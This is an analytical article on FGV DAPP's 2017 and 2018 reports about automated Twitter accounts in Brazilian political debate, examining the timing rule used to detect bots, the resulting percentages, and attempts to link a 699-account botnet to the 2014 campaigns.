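# Marco Aurélio Ruediger and FGV DAPP's 2017 report on bots in Brazilian politics

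## The report, its authors and the political events it studied

*Robôs, redes sociais e política no Brasil* (2017), titled *Bots, social networks and politics in Brazil* in English, is a report on automated social media accounts in Brazilian political debate. FGV DAPP, the public policy department of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, published it on 20 August 2017, a little over a year before the next presidential election. The subtitle translates as "a study of illegitimate interference in public debate online, risks to democracy and the electoral process of 2018". The researchers estimated how much of the Twitter discussion of several events came from automated accounts, including the 2014 presidential race, the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff and the general strike of April 2017. Their estimates of more than 10% for the 2014 election and more than 20% among supporters of the strike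 became well known.

The Fundação Getulio Vargas, or FGV, is a Brazilian foundation that runs university schools and research centres. Marco Aurélio Ruediger directed its Department of Public Policy Analysis (DAPP) and is listed first among the report's eleven authors. The others are Amaro Grassi, Ana Freitas, Andressa da Silva Contarato, Carolina Taboada, Danilo Carvalho, Humberto Ferreira, Lucas Roberto da Silva, Pedro Lenhard, Rachel Bastos and Thomas Traumann. Ruediger has a doctorate in sociology and a master's degree in policy analysis, according to his staff profile, FGV Comunicação's *Marco Ruediger*. He now heads FGV's School of Communication, Media and Information, which grew out of DAPP, and sits on the internet and elections council of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), the court that runs and judges Brazilian elections.

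FGV DAPP meant the report as a warning. In the abstract, it told Brazilians that they were "not immune" to such manipulation and urged them to learn to recognise, filter and report it. It expected a bitter election in 2018 and wanted to map how people used bots beforehand, so that Brazil could avoid interference "as already seen in other countries". Other researchers had the same worry that year. Two months earlier, in *Computational Propaganda in Brazil*, Arnaudo (2017) had discussed Brazil alongside the American election and the British referendum of 2016, and had noted that the political data company that worked for the Trump and Brexit campaigns had just opened an office in São Paulo.

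The abstract moves quickly from false information to automated accounts, but the percentages concern only automation. They don't measure how much of the information was false, since bots can repeat true statements and people spread plenty of false ones by hand.

### Bots, retweets and camps

A bot (*robô* in Portuguese) is a social media account that posts automatically. The bots of 2014 to 2017 were mostly simple scripts that repeated or forwarded ready-made messages, not language models that could write their own. Many automated accounts are legitimate, such as those that post a newspaper's headlines or a weather service's forecasts. FGV DAPP worried about the ones that pose as ordinary citizens and make a politician or cause look more popular than it is.

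On Twitter the easiest way to do that was to retweet, which means republishing another user's message to one's own followers. Twitter displayed the number of retweets beside each message and published a list of "trending topics", the words and hashtags (labels beginning with #) whose use was rising fastest. A few hundred accounts that retweet on command can therefore make a message look popular and may push a hashtag onto the list, where real users see it and start using it. A botnet is a set of bots that act together, apparently under one operator. Retweets also show who sides with whom, since people mostly retweet those they agree with. A camp is a group of accounts that mostly retweet one another and share a political side, such as the supporters of the strike.

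In practice, accounts did not always fit these definitions. A campaign consultant told Arnaudo that one person in her campaign ran roughly 250 accounts, with much of their activity automated. A political scientist described "cyborgs", accounts that are part human and part program. Other fake accounts were run entirely by people. Ortellado (2017), a professor of public policy at the University of São Paulo, wrote in a newspaper column that Brazilian marketing agencies had sold invented personas since at least 2012, with employees who each ran several of them and spent their days making friends and commenting to order. Such a persona deceives people at least as well as a bot does, but a count of automated accounts would probably miss it.

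People can also easily be mistaken for bots. A communications researcher pointed out to Arnaudo that committed party supporters, like bots, tend to post about a single subject. Content alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an account is automated.

None of this cost much. Arnaudo found a company called Brasil Liker that offered 10,000 "likes" on Facebook posts for 90 reais. He cites a 2014 estimate that Brazilians spent over 95% of their social media time on Facebook. Twitter was a small part of the country's online life, but researchers could collect its messages, while much of the campaigning on Facebook and WhatsApp took place in groups that outsiders could not see.

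### From the 2014 election to the strike of 2017

Rousseff belonged to the Workers' Party (PT), a centre-left party that had governed Brazil since 2003. In October 2014 she stood for a second term. Her main opponents were Aécio Neves of the centre-right Brazilian Social Democracy Party (PSDB) and Marina Silva of the smaller Brazilian Socialist Party. Silva came third in the first round and was eliminated. Rousseff beat Neves by 51.64% to 48.36% in the second round on 26 October.

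Rousseff's opponents began to call for impeachment within weeks. The economy was sliding into recession, and the corruption investigation known as Lava Jato ("Car Wash") was uncovering bribes that companies had paid for public contracts, many of them with the state oil company Petrobras. On 15 March 2015 very large crowds marched against the government; Arnaudo puts the number in São Paulo at over a million. Police counted 33,000 people at a rally for Rousseff two days earlier, while the organisers counted 175,000. In a poll taken just after the march, 62% of Brazilians disapproved of her government. More protests followed in April, August and December, and in March 2016 the two sides held large demonstrations on successive days.

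Rousseff was formally charged with manipulating the government's accounts. The Senate suspended her on 12 May 2016 and removed her from office at the end of August. Her vice-president, Michel Temer, took over. His party, the PMDB, had been her coalition partner before turning against her. Rousseff's supporters believed her former allies had removed her to stop Lava Jato from reaching them, while her opponents believed she was being held accountable for her conduct. This dispute continued after the impeachment and shaped the camps that FGV DAPP found on Twitter.

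Brazil held municipal elections in October 2016, and FGV DAPP examined the São Paulo contest, according to the Wilson Center's *Bots in Brazil*. On 28 April 2017, the trade union federations held a general strike against Temer's proposed reforms, mainly to pensions and labour law.

### What Brazilians already suspected

People talked about bots during nearly all of these events. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* and a research group at the Federal University of Espírito Santo monitored hashtags during a televised debate between Rousseff and Neves in 2014. According to Arnaudo, tweets with hashtags about Neves and the debate tripled within 15 minutes of the start, while those for Rousseff rose far more slowly. Arnaudo takes the jump as a strong sign of bots, but it is a weaker sign than he allows, because a debate starts at a fixed time and an organised group of human supporters could produce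 a similar burst. The Espírito Santo group found bots promoting both candidates that year, and bots on both sides of the impeachment dispute in March 2015.

Later that October, Muda Mais, an online group that supported Rousseff, published a list of more than 60 accounts and alleged that each had automatically retweeted Neves more than 180 times. Her party linked automated attacks on her to a businessman who had received 130,000 reais for work on the Neves campaign. It asked for fines under the electoral law, which barred campaigns from paying to spread their material on social networks and required the accounts that promoted it to belong to actual people. These accusations came from a rival in a close race, but they were more specific than most because anyone could look up the listed accounts.

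On 17 March 2015, two days after the great protest march, *O Estado de S. Paulo* published the contents of a confidential memo from Rousseff's government on the presidency's failures in communication. The newspaper's summary the next morning, *Documento do Planalto avalia que País vive 'caos político'* (2015), attributes the unsigned memo to the presidency's communications office, Secom, then under Thomas Traumann. Bucci (2015), a journalist and professor, attacked the memo in the same newspaper and listed the faults its writers blamed for the government's troubles. One was that bots that had defended the government on social networks had been switched off.

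According to Arnaudo, the memo's writers estimated that the Neves campaign had spent 10 million reais on bots for Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp, and alleged that the spending had continued after the vote, benefiting groups that opposed Rousseff. They also estimated that opposition pages were reaching about 80 million people, compared with 22 million for the pages of the party and the presidency. Arnaudo describes the memo as an internal party document, but the newspaper that obtained it is the better source on its origin. Congresso em Foco's *Dilma aceita demissão de chefe da comunicação do Planalto* (2015) also attributes it to Secom.

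The memo is good evidence that automated accounts had been used on the government's side, because Rousseff's officials had no reason to make that up. They had every reason to exaggerate what Neves had spent, so the memo is poor evidence of how many bots had been used on his side.

Traumann resigned on 25 March. Reuters' *Brazil president's spokesman resigns after leaked memo* (2015) connects his departure with the leak, although Rousseff's two-sentence statement did not mention it. Congresso em Foco adds that he had wanted to leave for some time. He later joined DAPP. Institut Montaigne's short biography, *Thomas Traumann*, identifies the former communications minister as an associate researcher there, so he is the Traumann among the report's eleven authors. This means a co-author of the 2017 report had run the office whose staff regretted the loss of friendly bots in 2015. His former role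 is a reason to look closely at how the team counted, but it hardly proves a bias towards Rousseff, since the team reported heavy use of bots among her supporters.

The strike of April 2017 renewed suspicions about bots. Supporters posted under #BrasilEmGreve ("Brazil on strike"), which reached second place in the country's trending topics, and opponents answered with #AGreveFracassou ("the strike failed"). Trendsmap, a service that tracks hashtags by place, showed the opponents' Portuguese hashtag trending in India. CartaCapital (2017), a Brazilian magazine, reported this as grounds for suspecting bots and mentioned that India was known for "click farms", businesses whose workers create false profiles and sell popularity to clients. Two weeks after the strike, Ortellado's column stated as fact that operators in India had used bots to push the hashtag.

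That went further than the evidence. Few people in India have a reason to discuss a Brazilian strike in Portuguese, so somebody probably paid for the activity. But click farms employ people, and a trend on a map doesn't show whether the posts came from them or from scripts. Neither article identified the accounts or measured their share of the discussion.

Public suspicion fell on the strike's opponents, but FGV DAPP's best-known figure for the event, the 20%, concerns the strike's supporters. Anyone who had followed the argument over the Indian trend would have expected the headline figure to be about the opponents. The suspicion and the figure are compatible, since both sides may have had help.

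By the summer of 2017, Brazilians had accusations from both parties and a few academic studies, but no common measure that covered all the events. FGV DAPP tried to provide one, and mainly claimed that bots had been active on every major side. According to the summary of the English version, *Bots, social networks and politics in Brazil* (2017), bots produced about a fifth of the interactions among Neves's supporters in the second round of the 2014 election and among Rousseff's supporters during the impeachment protests.

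The authors argued that bots can mislead politicians, journalists and voters, who look at social networks to learn what other people think. If a good part of what they see comes from bots, they will misjudge how much support a candidate or a protest has, and may act on the mistake. The authors therefore held that nobody could properly understand a social movement that began online without first identifying the bots in it. They described the use of bots as a larger-scale version of an old practice, slander and the manipulation of debate. Ruediger called it a "threat to the quality of public debate in Brazil".

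## How the 2017 report counted bots, and what it found

For each event it studied, FGV DAPP collected tweets about the event, marked the accounts that looked automated, mapped who had interacted with whom, and calculated how much of the interaction came from the marked accounts. The percentages can be no more accurate than the marking, which relied mainly on how fast an account posted.

### From tweets to a percentage

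FGV DAPP counted an account as automated if it had published more than one message in less than a second, and had done so more than once. This wording of the rule comes from the second volume, published in March 2018. Nobody can type two messages in a second, and retweeting twice by hand usually takes longer, but a script can send a whole list at once. Requiring a repeat excludes some accidents, such as a phone sending two waiting posts together when it regains its signal.

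The rule sets no minimum share of an account's activity that must look automatic. Two fast bursts are enough, even among thousands of ordinary posts, so accounts that post a lot are more likely to qualify. The Wilson Center wrote that the accounts "created one post per second, if not more", which suggests far more activity than the rule required.

The team also checked which application had sent each tweet. Twitter at the time attached the application's name to every tweet, such as its own phone app or a service for scheduling posts. Santos, Ituassu and colleagues, in *Das milícias digitais ao comportamento coordenado*, describe the 2017 method as using both the interval between tweets and the use of platforms for automatic publishing, but they don't explain how the team combined the two. The application check would have made the count more cautious if an account had to fail both tests, or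 larger if failing either was enough. In the second volume, FGV DAPP mentioned only the timing rule when it reported finding 16,877 automated accounts in four datasets. Those datasets covered the Globo television debates before each round of the 2014 election, the impeachment and the general strike.

On the interaction map, each account is a point, each interaction is a line, and the camps appear as clusters. In *Bots as agents of expression*, Regattieri (2019) explains one common way to find the clusters, which she used on tweets from the 2014 election. A program puts each account in its own group, then moves accounts between groups whenever this raises a score called modularity. The score is the share of all lines that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if each account kept its number of lines but connected at random. The program then treats each group as a single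 point and repeats the process until the score stops rising. The researcher gives the large groups political labels based on what they post. A bot that retweets only Neves will be placed in the Neves camp whoever runs it, so its place on the map is not evidence that his campaign paid for it.

Finally, FGV DAPP divided the interactions credited to bots by all the interactions in the camp or event. Its summaries don't make clear whether the bot had to be the account that retweeted or the one that was retweeted. The abstract refers to interactions that bots "provoked", and the second volume to interactions they "motivated". Either word could cover a bot retweeting a person, a person retweeting a bot, or both. The Wilson Center's word, "involved", suggests both.

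Suppose a camp produces 10,000 retweets. Bots make 1,500 of them, and another 500 are people's retweets of bots. The bots' share is 15% if only their own retweets count, but 20% if the retweets they receive count as well. The gap would often be smaller, since bots retweet more than people do and attract fewer retweets, according to research that Regattieri cites.

News accounts are an exception. The most shared message in her data was a tweet from G1, Globo's news site, that read "Dilma chega" ("Dilma arrives") and had 48,016 retweets. If a news account like that met the timing rule, and the retweets it received were included, tens of thousands of people's retweets would be counted as bot activity.

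### What FGV DAPP found

FGV DAPP gave its main results as rounded figures in the abstracts of the Portuguese and English versions.

| Event | Date | Whose interactions | Share from bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | 2014 | All users | More than 10% |
| Presidential election, second round | October 2014 | Neves supporters | Almost 20% |
| Impeachment protests | 2015, according to the Wilson Center | Rousseff supporters | More than 20% |
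| General strike | April 2017 | Strike supporters | More than 20% |

The 10% figure probably covers much less than the whole campaign. The only 2014 datasets that FGV DAPP names in the second volume are from the two Globo debates, and the Wilson Center ties the 10% to the second-round debate. Twitter activity was unusually high on the day of that debate, 24 October, which accounts for 1.24 million of the 2.35 million tweets in Regattieri's dataset for 19 to 27 October 2014. Campaigns had good reason to run bots that night, but more ordinary people were tweeting too, so the bots' share on other days could have been higher or lower.

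In the second volume, FGV DAPP wrote that bots had accounted for up to 20% of interactions during the second-round debate, but it did not name a camp. This is most likely the Neves figure again. If it comes from the same debate as the 10% figure, either the Neves camp produced more than half of all interactions that night or other camps had bots too.

The Wilson Center gives no percentage for the 2016 São Paulo election. It reports that bots gathered at the extremes of the political spectrum at each event. FGV DAPP wrote in the second volume that bots inflated "more radical" positions.

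The interaction map suggests that bots worked inside the opposing camps rather than among the users between them. It is weaker evidence that they favoured extreme politics, because an account's position depends on whom it retweets and who retweets it. An account that retweets only one side, as a simple bot does, will tend to sit far from the other side, even if the messages it repeats are moderate. Neves and Rousseff themselves came from centre-right and centre-left parties.

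Three of the four percentages in the table describe a single camp, and a camp's figure can be much larger than the figure for the whole discussion. Suppose an event produces 100,000 interactions and one camp makes 20,000 of them. If bots cause 20% of that camp's interactions, that is 4,000 interactions, or 4% of the whole. Bots in other camps would add to that. The advertising news site LBBOnline did not make this distinction when it reported that bots influenced nearly 20% of all political discussions on social networks.

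4% of the accounts wouldn't necessarily be bots either, because 40 accounts could produce all 4,000 retweets at 100 each. Activity was concentrated in this way in Regattieri's data, where the ten most active of nearly 350,000 users published about 23,000 tweets in a week, roughly 1% of the total. The percentages also don't measure how many people saw the bots' messages, since a retweet by an account without followers raises the retweet count but may reach nobody. And we can't tell from a count of interactions whether the bots changed any votes.

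### How far to trust the timing rule

If an account posts twice within a second more than once, that is good evidence that it uses automation but much weaker evidence that it deceives anyone. A newspaper's feed may send three headlines at once, and a trade union's press office may schedule several posts for nine o'clock, each written by a real employee. Speed alone therefore can't distinguish malicious bots from legitimate ones, and FGV DAPP didn't explain in the second volume how it had told them apart.

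The timing rule misses slower bots. Arnaudo describes a botnet of 3,500 accounts that researchers at the Federal University of Espírito Santo found during Rio de Janeiro's 2016 mayoral election. The accounts attacked Marcelo Freixo, the left-wing candidate, with the same phrase, often 100 or more times an hour. Since 100 posts spread evenly over an hour are 36 seconds apart, the rule would have missed all of these accounts unless they posted in bursts. Finding them requires comparing the messages themselves, as FGV DAPP did for other accounts in 2018 with its identical-message method.

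The rule also misses the invented personas that marketing agencies sold. BBC Brasil's investigation of this trade, republished as *Inside the World of Brazil's Social Media Cyborgs* (2019), found at least 100 fake accounts active on Twitter and Facebook during the 2014 election. Their operators mixed political messages with personal details and everyday posts, which made the accounts much harder to detect.

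The rule is strict and misses many fake accounts, but the percentages are a minimum only if the interactions it misses outnumber those it wrongly includes. To check this, researchers would need to test the rule on a verified sample of accounts already known to be bots or people. FGV DAPP presents no such sample in the second volume.

Small error rates matter here because most accounts belong to people. Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss an event, 2,000 of them are bots, and the rule finds half of the bots. If it also marks one in every 100 human accounts, it produces 1,000 correct results and 980 false positives. If it marks one in every 1,000, it produces only 98 false positives. The lower rate is more plausible for people who post by hand, since few of them could meet the rule even once. The rate for people who use scheduling tools is unknown, and their accounts are often the busiest, so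 each mistake would add many interactions to the bots' share.

Some indirect evidence supports FGV DAPP's method. If it mainly picked up news feeds and busy activists, it should find a high share of bots at every big debate. But *#ElectionWatch* (Ruediger, 2018) attributed only about 3% of interactions around the first presidential debate of 2018 to automated profiles. This supports the method only if the team was still using a comparable test.

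Other researchers have found that bot counts depend heavily on the test used. Santos and colleagues studied accounts that replied to mayoral candidates in five Brazilian cities in 2020. They used PegaBot, a Brazilian tool that scores accounts on their profile, network, the sentiment of their words and the timing of their posts. Of the two large clusters that stood out, one attacked opponents of President Jair Bolsonaro and the other supported left-wing candidates. The left-wing cluster had less than half as many bots as the other when judged by timing, but about two-thirds to three-quarters as many when judged by sentiment or network.

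PegaBot's timing score is based on how often an account posts, while FGV DAPP's rule is based on gaps of under a second, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It is still a reason to be cautious about comparing camps. If one candidate's supporters prefer scripts that post in bursts and another's prefer slower scripts or paid staff, the timing rule will count more bots on the first side even when both sides cheat equally.

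Regattieri discusses the risk of false positives with Botometer, a widely used tool that scores how closely a Twitter account's behaviour resembles that of known bots. A person who behaves like a bot may get a high score. FGV DAPP's rule is less prone to this because it looks for something that people can hardly do by hand. Anyone with the data can also check why the rule marked an account. Santos and colleagues complain that many detection tools don't allow such checks, so investigators who get different answers can't find out why.

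Twitter made a more general objection to outside counts in 2018, when it responded to Trending Botics, a bot monitor that the news site Congresso em Foco had launched with an advertising agency. According to Congresso em Foco, Twitter said that outsiders usually rely on limited external information to decide whether an account is improperly automated. The objection applies to FGV DAPP too, because its researchers saw only what accounts published. Twitter could also see the addresses users logged in from, their devices and their phone numbers, any of which might reveal that one person ran a hundred accounts.

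FGV DAPP has a fair answer on automation, since outsiders can see two posts within a second as easily as Twitter can. Its answer on impropriety is weaker, because impropriety depends on who runs an account and why. Twitter's own record was also imperfect. Regattieri cites an experiment in which researchers ran 120 bots and found that even simple ones could get past the company's defences fairly easily. Twitter, which had a commercial interest in low estimates, did not offer its own count in reply to Trending Botics. It said it could not comment on the results because it had not seen the accounts in question.

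### Repeating the count

FGV DAPP wrote in the second volume that others could replicate its work because the information came from public, freely accessible sources. That was reasonable in 2018 but is much less true now, because Twitter stopped showing the name of the sending application in late 2022 and ended free access to its data in 2023, shortly before it became X. A new collection of this size would be expensive and could not use half of the original method.

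It would also be incomplete, because suspended and deleted accounts disappear along with their tweets, and bots are more likely than most accounts to have been suspended or deleted. Names don't help in tracing the remaining accounts, because a name can pass from one account to another. *Bots, Elections, and Controversies* (2023), a later study of Brazilian elections on Twitter, found a large network of accounts that shared names, including a few accounts that had each used more than 100.

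The most practical way to check the 2017 figures would be for FGV to release its original data. Other researchers could easily rerun the timing rule, which needs only an account number and a precise time for each tweet. They could then count retweets in each direction, remove news organisations and see how much the percentages changed. Applying the rule to a new event would be harder. Since December 2017 users have been able to write a series of tweets and publish them together, so ordinary people could now meet the rule without outside software.

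### Comparison with other studies

Arnaudo and Regattieri both support FGV DAPP's claim that bots worked for opposing sides, but neither measured the bots' share of interactions. Arnaudo collected his own tweets from 27 February to 27 March 2017 and from 1 to 14 May, so his data don't cover the general strike on 28 April. For earlier events he relied on interviews and other researchers. One team he cites found that bots had generated the most retweeted messages about the impeachment protests of March 2015. Another collected tweets around a demonstration for Rousseff on 18 March 2016 and found significant bot activity both for and against her. These results make it more plausible that her supporters used bots heavily, but they aren't evidence that the share was 20% rather than 10% or 30%.

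Regattieri's study is closer to a direct comparison because her data cover the second-round debate. The data came from the Espírito Santo laboratory that had earlier treated a sudden rise in hashtags for Neves as a sign of bots. She concluded that both campaigns had used botnets to push their hashtags, #Aecio45PeloBrasil and #SomosTodosDilma ("we are all Dilma"), during debates and in the last days before the vote. She did not think bots alone explained how far the hashtags spread. About two-thirds of the tweets were retweets, and the most shared were largely jokes about the candidates.

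Her evidence about particular accounts is weaker. She lists the ten most active and sees signs of automation in them, but allows that they may include activists, paid marketers and fans. The headings in her table appear to be swapped, because one account is listed with 2,240 tweets in total but 3,844 retweets of others. With the headings corrected, seven of the ten did almost nothing but retweet, as simple bots do. However, the account with 2,240 tweets wrote 1,451 replies, which seems unlikely for a script of that period. Even the accounts that mostly retweeted could be people. One made 2,401 retweets in the week, or about one every three minutes through a 16-hour day, which an obsessive person could do by hand. The timing rule would be a better test of such an account than the number of its posts.

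## The 2018 attempt to trace bots to the 2014 campaigns

The percentages in the 2017 report did not show who ran the bots. In March 2018, seven months before the next presidential election, FGV DAPP published a second volume that tried to connect some of the 2014 accounts with the campaigns of Neves, Silva and Rousseff. Ruediger wrote it with five colleagues, who did not include Traumann.

The team started from accounts that looked automated and checked which websites they linked to. It then looked up who owned the sites and searched for payments to related companies in the financial records that parties and candidates had filed with the TSE. In all three cases, this led to websites on the candidate's side. The team did not identify anyone who had bought bots, and FGV DAPP wrote that it had not set out to do so.

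### The 699 accounts

For Neves and Silva, the team took tweets that named the presidential candidates and looked for accounts that had posted identical content at the same date and time. This method can catch bots that the timing rule misses. If an operator makes 500 accounts retweet Neves at the same moment and then leaves them idle until the next day, no account posts twice within a second, but the simultaneous retweets are hard to explain by chance.

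The method requires precise timestamps, because all retweets of a message are identical and many real people may retweet a candidate within the same minute. FGV DAPP didn't state whether "the same time" meant the same minute or the same second, or how many matches it required, so the evidence could range from poor (one match to the minute) to very good (repeated matches to the second).

The search produced 699 accounts that leaned towards Neves, most of which were almost certainly bots. Of these accounts, 508 joined Twitter on 2 and 3 August 2013 and last tweeted between 5 October 2014, the day of the first round, and 2 November, a week after the second. The usernames also look computer-generated. The 17 that FGV DAPP printed in its discussion of profile pictures, including @xotiraxafyv and @bejefydykyt, all have 11 or 12 letters, with consonants and vowels alternating if "y" counts as a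 vowel.

FGV DAPP's figures for the accounts' posts are inconsistent. It reported 773,703 posts and an average of 419 per account, but dividing the total by 699 gives about 1,107, and dividing it by 508 gives about 1,523. An average of 419 would require nearly 1,850 accounts. FGV DAPP's English summary gives the same two numbers without explanation. The 419 could be a median if a minority of accounts posted far more than the rest, but this is less likely because FGV DAPP remarked that the accounts it pictured had similar numbers of tweets. FGV DAPP may have made a mistake or taken the total from a larger group.

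Over the 15 months from August 2013 to the end of the election, the average of 1,107 posts works out to between two and three a day, and the average of 419 to less than one. A search for unusually busy accounts would have missed these ones.

FGV DAPP cited two blog posts from 2014 that had already reported on these bots. According to their titles, the first, from 8 October, named 406 fake profiles, and the second, from 6 November, put the number at 699, the same as FGV DAPP's count. Two independent searches would both arrive at 699 only if each had found the whole network and nothing else. It is more likely that FGV DAPP started from the published list or that both used a common source, in which case the match does not confirm either count.

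The Espírito Santo laboratory had found signs of bots in Neves's Twitter network even earlier, by June 2014, according to IHU Unisinos (2014), a Brazilian university institute's news site.

### What the accounts shared

FGV DAPP collected the last 200 tweets from each of the 699 accounts and examined about 30,000 links in them. It listed these links to campaign sites:

| Candidate | Content of the linked page | Dates in October 2014 | Shares |
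|---|---|---|---|
| Neves | Page for the hashtag #CabraDoBem | 9–10 | 73 |
| Neves | News of a rally in Belo Horizonte | 12 | 76 |
| Neves | Letter on public higher education | 14 | 93 |
| Neves | Tool for making a campaign avatar | 21 | 13 |
| Neves | Live video of a campaign event and a debate | 22–24 | 128 |
| Silva | Her campaign site, with various messages | 4–13 | 401 |

The Neves links add up to 383 shares, or about 1.3% of the links examined. Silva's site accounts for another 1.3%. FGV DAPP said campaign sites were among the most frequent links but didn't describe the other 97%. The Wilson Center went well beyond this evidence when it wrote that most of the bots' content came from just a few websites.

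If the missing 97% of links led mainly to shops and celebrity news, the accounts were probably general-purpose bots that did political work among other jobs, but links to pro-Neves blogs would make them look much more like a campaign tool. The sample also favours political content, because it consists of each account's last 200 tweets and most of the accounts stopped tweeting around the election. The team examined at most 139,800 tweets, or 18% of the reported total.

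The Silva links are hard to explain if the Neves campaign ran the botnet. Until 5 October she was competing with Neves for a place in the second round, and his campaign had little reason to spread the several messages that asked people to vote for her that Sunday. It did have a reason to spread another message, which announced her position on the second round, in which she backed Neves.

A commercial operator with several clients would explain both sets of links. *Inside the World of Brazil's Social Media Cyborgs* reports that a man whom BBC Brasil called Pedro said he had run 20 fake accounts in 2014 for a Rio public relations company whose clients included several leading politicians. It's also possible that the operator made the bots copy well-known politicians so that the bots would look like ordinary users.

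### From the websites to Storm

Every message FGV DAPP listed was a retweet of an official account, either the candidate's own or that of the PSDB in Minas Gerais, Neves's home state. The links led to official sites, as would be expected. Brazil's domain registry, NIC.br, listed the PSDB's Minas Gerais branch as the owner of Neves's domain and Rede Sustentabilidade, Silva's own party, as the owner of hers. The owner of a linked site probably wrote or approved the original message, but anyone could have had bots retweet it.

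In Neves's case, FGV DAPP also looked for companies and focused on Storm Security, a technology firm with offices in Rio and New York that advertised web and mobile development. According to TSE records, the campaign paid Storm Development R$56,000 on 3 October 2014 and again on 17 October. The PSDB's finance committee for the presidential race paid a third invoice for R$56,000 and recorded it as a donation to the campaign. FGV DAPP reported the total of R$168,000 as three payments by the campaign.

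The evidence connecting Storm to the bots is weak. FGV DAPP wrote that sites associated with Storm were among those the botnet linked to most often, but none of the links it listed was on a Storm domain. It also reported that the registry named the Neves campaign as the owner of Storm's domain, and gave the same tax number for the campaign and for Storm. A campaign and its contractor have separate tax numbers, so FGV DAPP or the registry probably mixed up two records.

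The most ordinary explanation is that Storm built or maintained websites for the campaign. The avatar tool and the live video page are the kind of work Storm advertised. FGV DAPP described the payments only as for technology services, and they would look the same whether or not Storm had also supplied bots. FGV DAPP stated in a note under its diagram of the case that it had not identified any purchase of bots by the Neves campaign. It printed no reply from Storm or any of the three campaigns.

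Even so, somebody probably paid for the retweets. Few enthusiasts would keep hundreds of accounts for more than a year and abandon most of them around an election. An invitation to make a campaign avatar also seldom spreads far by itself. The customer could have been the campaign, the party, a contractor or a wealthy supporter.

FGV DAPP named no company or payment in Silva's case, but in its executive summary it reported links between the campaigns and companies that had served all three candidates.

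### Rousseff and Muda Mais

FGV DAPP used a different procedure for Rousseff. It took the 16,877 accounts that the timing rule had marked and searched their tweets for links to her official site, dilma.com.br, and to Muda Mais, the site that had accused Neves of using bots. It found 430 accounts that had linked to Muda Mais and 79 that had linked to dilma.com.br.

FGV DAPP called the 430 accounts a botnet, but posting fast and linking to the same popular site don't show that the accounts had one operator. It also pictured three identical messages, but these all came from one original, as any three retweets of a message do. The 430 are about 2.5% of the 16,877 marked accounts. Their share among those active in 2014 would be higher, because the 16,877 also include accounts from the impeachment and strike datasets. The 430 can't be compared with the 699 to decide which campaign had more bots,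 because the team used different tests to find the two groups.

To connect Muda Mais with the campaign, FGV DAPP relied on a TSE injunction of 16 September 2014. It wrote that the decision had identified Digital Polis, which had registered dilma.com.br, as the internet arm of Polis Propaganda, the advertising company that owned Muda Mais. According to Congresso em Foco's *TSE determina que site que apoia Dilma seja retirado do ar* (2014), however, this was an argument made by Silva's coalition, which had brought the case. The coalition also argued that the same team ran both sites.

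The judge, Herman Benjamin, suspended Muda Mais for another reason. Electoral law barred companies from carrying campaign advertising on their websites, even free of charge, and nobody had registered Muda Mais with the court as a campaign site. He described the site as "desvinculado" (unconnected) from Rousseff's campaign, which is almost the opposite of what FGV DAPP concluded from his decision.

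Two days later the PT told the court that it owned Muda Mais. Benjamin then allowed the site to return and called the irregularities purely formal, as Congresso em Foco's *Ministro do TSE acata recurso do PT e libera site em apoio* (2014) reported. FGV DAPP left this out, although the party's own claim to the site is better evidence of a connection than an accusation by Rousseff's opponent.

In April 2015 the full court fined Rousseff's coalition and Polis the maximum amount, R$30,000, over the site. According to Congresso em Foco, Dias Toffoli, the court's president, saw a "symbiosis" between them and thought it obvious that the coalition had known about the site. The court dismissed the complaint against Rousseff herself. FGV DAPP mentioned the fine, and the ruling supports its claim about the website much better than the injunction does. But the court was deciding who was responsible for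 the website, so it had no reason to consider who ran the 430 accounts.

The team also found invoices from Polis for R$3.1 million in the PT's records. The latest was dated 29 May 2014, over a month before the official campaign began. The invoices show that the party was a major client of Polis, but FGV DAPP reported nothing in them about bots.

### The Russian pictures

FGV DAPP examined 404 profile pictures from the 699 accounts and decided that some looked Russian. One was a still from a film about Italians in Russia, another had Red Square in the background, and a third showed a car with a Russian number plate. Others were cat memes with Russian captions, and Google's image search traced several more to Russian websites. FGV DAPP concluded that somebody might have bought or produced the services abroad, above all in Russia. It printed the pictures beside a quotation from a fellow of the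 Atlantic Council, an American think tank, about Russian meddling in elections.

Pictures from the 17 accounts that FGV DAPP named make up about 4% of those it examined. Even if many more had come from Russian websites, this would be weak evidence of a Russian political operation, because anyone who wanted to pass as a Brazilian voter would avoid Russian captions and pick a plausible name. BBC's *Fake profiles boosted Brazilian ex-president Dilma* describes a more carefully invented profile from the 2010 election, "Armando Santiago Jr", supposedly a married 56-year-old man from the small city of Poços de Caldas. The botnet's accounts would not have needed such details if they were only used to raise the number of retweets.

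A simpler explanation is that somebody bought the accounts in bulk from a seller who had filled them with copied pictures. Such a seller could register a large batch in two days, copy pictures automatically from any website, and find customers later. This would explain why most of the accounts were a year old when the campaign began. A program that draws on a limited collection of pictures will also reuse some of them, which would explain why two accounts had the same picture with a Russian inscription and two others had the same Russian meme of the film character Borat. The seller may well have been Russian, but someone in another country could also have copied Russian pictures.

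There was a market for such accounts by 2018. During that year's truckers' strike, journalists who had joined the strikers' WhatsApp groups received advertisements for bots, according to the Wilson Center. The center also noted that nobody had definitively explained the Russian pictures.

Nunes, Santana and da Silva (2021), in *The Role of Bots in the Disinformation Process in Brazilian Politics*, concluded from earlier studies that a botnet active in Brazil had also been used in elections elsewhere. They added that nobody knew who was involved or why. Even if they are right, this isn't evidence that a government was involved, because a botnet for hire would also operate in several countries.

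### Recommendations for 2018

FGV DAPP thought the danger would be greater in 2018, when campaigns could spend public money on promoting themselves online. It contrasted this with 2014, wrongly claiming that Brazil had no rules for internet campaigning then. The fine over Muda Mais was for breaking such rules.

It recommended that campaigns continuously report their spending, especially on digital services, to the TSE and the public. It also recommended that Brazil create a platform where people could register and report bots, along with tools for auditing online campaigns, and that public authorities acquire the technical skill to detect bots and foreign interference in time to act.

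The Storm payments are a good argument for more detailed spending reports. If the invoices had itemised the work, readers could have seen what the campaign said it was buying. A campaign that bought bots would be unlikely to list them, but it would then have to file a false description, which investigators could check with the contractor.

The reporting platform is a riskier idea. Party activists could use it to denounce their opponents' supporters, and each false positive would put a real person under public suspicion. FGV DAPP didn't explain who would check the reports.

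Technical training would help officials recognise botnets, but that is often not enough to identify who operates them. FGV DAPP had the 699 usernames and still could not establish who ran them. To find out, investigators would need evidence such as Twitter's login records or the seller's customer list, and a court order would probably help them more than better software.

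## Later volumes, and how the press and public bodies used the findings

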